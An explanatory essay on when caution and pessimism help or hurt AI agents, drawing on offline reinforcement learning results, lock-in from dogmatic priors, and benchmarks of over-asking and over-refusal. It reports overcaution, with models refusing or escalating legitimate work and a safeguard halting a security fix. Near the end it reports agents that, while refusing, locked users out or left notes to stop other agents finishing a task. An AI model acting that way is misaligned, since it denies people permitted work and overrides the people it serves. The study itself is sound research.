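In offline reinforcement learning, researchers can measure how caution affects returns by weakening the penalty on value estimates and running the resulting policy. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues loosened the penalty in conservative Q-learning and gave rare kinds of data more weight. On the D4RL benchmark, the score rose from 58.0 to 96.8 on Hopper data from a mediocre policy, and from 26.7 to 46.2 on data that a two-legged walking robot had produced during training. On expert data for the same walker, it fell from 153.9 to 108.3. Because they made both changes at once, the gains may not all come from the weaker penalty. When they loosened the penalty too far, the value estimates grew without limit and the returns fell to about zero.

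More recent work also finds that an intermediate penalty works best. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for training agents for families of related tasks. It reports that a penalty weight of 5.0 noticeably lowered performance on two running tasks compared with 0.5 or 1.0, but made little difference on a third.

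In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns 100 world-models from the record and maximizes its average reward over them instead of assuming the worst. It also remembers what has happened since it started to act, so it can try an uncertain course of action and abandon it if it goes badly.

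A choice between two levers illustrates the advantage an averaging agent can have over a cautious one. The record covers only the first lever, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the cautious agent always pulls the first lever, whatever the second is worth. The averaging agent tries the second lever briefly and then settles on the better one. Suppose the second lever pays 1 with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent has 100 pulls. The cautious agent earns 50 on average. An agent that starts with ten pulls of the second lever earns about 90 if that lever is good and 46 if it is bad. Trying the second lever is worthwhile only because a bad pull loses so little. If one pull could destroy the machine, the agent would have no chance to learn from it.

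On the full benchmarks, NEUBAY came close to the best conservative methods in some cases and fell far behind in others.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

In the last two rows, the comparison is with the best method that also learns world models. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality records and 5 of 7 medium-quality records with a fair variety of actions, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality records with little variety.

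Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself gives a cleaner test, since everything else stays the same.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

A little pessimism did not lower the average score on D4RL, but a lot of it lowered the average by more than a quarter on both benchmarks. Pessimism still helped a lot in some cases. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, for example, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favors a penalty weight of 0, meaning no pessimism, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for that weight.

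To avoid overestimates, NEUBAY also needs to plan over long simulated runs, often hundreds of steps, so that it relies less on its own estimate of what comes afterwards. When the researchers shortened the runs, the D4RL average fell to 22.5 and the value estimates became far too high. They also tuned two settings for each record by running the policy in the real environment, as is usual in this field. An agent that has only a record can't do this. Buckman and colleagues make the same objection to tuning the degree of pessimism. In their tests on simplified Atari games, the pessimistic method usually did well, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation, even where a method without pessimism was close to optimal.

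Researchers have also studied theoretically when an agent can do without pessimism. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. To come within ε of the best policy under this modified reward, their method without pessimism needs an amount of data proportional to 1/ε, where ordinary guarantees require 1/ε². But the guarantee contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), where H is the number of steps and η grows as the penalty shrinks. With five steps and η at 1, this factor is about 10 trillion. A pessimistic version of the method removes it. With η at 0.01 the factor is only 1.35, so pessimism adds little if the penalty already keeps the agent close to the reference policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves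 that, for one-step problems and certain other penalties, a method without pessimism already needs as little data as possible. In both cases the agent is still penalized for departing from a familiar policy, which is itself a form of caution.

### How caution becomes permanent

An agent that avoids an action gathers no evidence about it, so the action's low bound may never rise. In the earlier example, the pessimistic agent chose A, which had 400 trials, over B, which had 4. If B is really worth 0.90 per task and A 0.70, the agent gives up a total value of 200 over the next 1,000 tasks. Another 22 trials of B would have changed its choice if B's average had stayed at 0.90, and the agent would have lost only about 15 on those trials even if B had turned out to be worthless. More trials of A shrink its margin and raise its bound, so B then needs 47 trials in total to overtake it, instead of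 26.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how extreme this lock-in can be. It constructs, in four steps, a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that ties AIXI to any given computable policy.

1. Build a trap, a world-model that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and pays 0 for ever after the first departure.
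2. Give the trap a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.
3. While the agent follows the policy, the trap and the mixture predict exactly the same observations. The agent's belief in the trap therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε).
4. A departure earns nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 otherwise, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε).

When ε is 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that departing from its policy triggers the trap, so it values a departure at no more than 0.09. It keeps to its policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than 0.1, even if another would earn 1. The agent therefore never departs, although one unpunished departure would disprove the trap.

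AIXI isn't pessimistic by design, so all the caution in this example comes from its starting weights. An agent that assumes the worst would avoid the trap even if it gave the trap much less weight, as long as the trap was plausible enough for the agent to consider. The twin world-model in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof is a trap of this kind, so their agent's protection against new harms also prevents harmless improvements.

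Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism as remedies. Both require the agent to test the supposed trap, which is unwise if it might be real. A mentor who knows the departure is safe can avoid this problem by making it first.

Agents that continue to learn after offline training face a milder form of lock-in. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if training reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the agent may not rediscover it later. For example, a policy that gives an action a one-in-a-million chance each time has only about a 1% chance of trying it in 10,000 opportunities. They recommend that such agents keep some probability on untested actions. Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

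### When waiting does harm

The calculations so far have treated declining to act as worth exactly 0. When delay does harm, the value of inaction needs a bound too. Suppose an intruder is copying files from a company's server and an agent could disconnect it. Disconnecting costs 2 in lost business and has at least a 0.5 chance of stopping the intruder, who will otherwise do 10 worth of damage. The lower bound on the value of disconnecting is −2 − (0.5 × 10) = −7. Waiting an hour for a person to decide would result in between 8 and 10 worth of damage. An agent that compares −7 with 0 will wait, even though waiting is worth at most −8.

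The agent should act if the lower bound on the value of acting is above the upper bound on the value of waiting, and wait if the lower bound for waiting is above the upper bound for acting. If the two ranges overlap, more information would help, but gathering it is also waiting and has the same downsides.

People who work on security have made complaints of this kind. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group in *The safety penalty*, says that restrictive AI models slow down teams responding to an attack. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the matter. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes a smaller case. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security flaws in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He complains that getting an exemption takes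 several business days and requires proof of identity. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, not to address an agent's doubts about its own success, but an unrepaired flaw is equally dangerous whatever the reason for the delay.

### Do current agents ask and refuse too much?

Some do, although the best evidence comes from tests rather than everyday use, and developers have since released newer models. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask for these facts through a tool that simulated a helpful colleague. Depending on the model and the type of task, 43% to 74% of the agents' questions were irrelevant, and the agents failed to ask about 39% to 86% of the missing facts.

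Instructing agents to ask more often would reduce the second error and probably increase the first. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, the figures were 35% and 26%. The agents lacked the ability to tell which gaps they couldn't fill themselves. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for both kinds of accuracy improved both, and the model also completed more tasks.

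DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was, then asked whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. They used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for two others, so those two would hand over most cases even if their predictions were always right. Suppose an error is as bad as four hand-overs. Acting on a case with an 85% chance of being right then has an expected loss of 0.6 hand-overs, so a model with a 91% threshold loses 0.4 of a hand-over each time it hands over such a case.

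A model's confidence did not predict its caution. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at about 97% on average, which was far too high, yet it was one of the two models most reluctant to act. An overseer who saw only its confidence would have expected it to act readily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one small model to calculate the expected costs before deciding, and it chose correctly in essentially every case, even on a type of decision absent from its training. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

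This suggests that better self-knowledge would reduce needless escalation more than a better decision rule would. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by proof, for a junior agent that can pass its work to a senior one. The excess loss depends on how badly calibrated the junior agent's estimate of its own success is. This loss shrinks with the square root of the number of past attempts with known outcomes, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. In the contract experiments by Barkan and colleagues, extra caution likewise helped only models that could already tell good contracts from bad ones.

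Earlier refusals can also make a model more likely to refuse again. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of earlier refusals in models' context and then gave them ordinary, legitimate tasks. With 20 examples, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.7% to 20.8% for Gemma4-4B, but stayed below 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An agent that keeps a record of its own refusals could therefore become more cautious without meeting any new danger.

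### Can designers reduce the cost?

An agent could be pessimistic only about chosen questions, as Cohen suggests in *safety cases for pessimism*. Suppose an agent checks each task for 20 unrelated dangers, and each check gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless tasks. If the alarms are independent and any one of them stops the agent, it declines 64% of harmless tasks. If it assumes the worst about only two of the dangers, it declines about 10%, but it takes ordinary risks with the other 18.

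Designers could also decide when an agent should use lower bounds based on the stakes instead of the topic. A coding agent could act on its best estimates in an isolated copy of a program, where a mistake only wastes time, and on lower bounds when it changes the live version. Its experiments in the copy would then provide trials that tighten the bounds. This limits lock-in, but only to the extent that the copy behaves like the live version.

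Cohen's second reply is to add demonstrations, so that no plausible world-model can predict disaster for a course of action that has repeatedly gone well. The rarer the predicted disaster, the more demonstrations this takes. One safe demonstration rules out a world-model in which the action always ends in disaster. If a world-model predicts disaster 1% of the time, about 460 safe demonstrations are needed to cut its weight a hundredfold relative to a model that predicts none, and at 0.1% about 4,600 are needed. Demonstrations also can't help with work that no mentor knows how to do.

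Cohen's last reply, that an idle agent does no damage, is a good reason to prefer too much caution to too little where mistakes are irreversible and delay does little harm. It doesn't apply to the intruder on the server, and it assumes that an agent that refuses does nothing else. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) lists reported cases in which agents that refused also took harmful actions, such as locking users out of their own systems or writing notes to stop other agents from finishing a task. hadad proposes that an agent should just stop and tell the user. But stopping can also do damage in the middle of a job. If an agent loses confidence and stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, the company has two incomplete databases. So before it begins, the agent needs a bound on the value of stopping at each stage.
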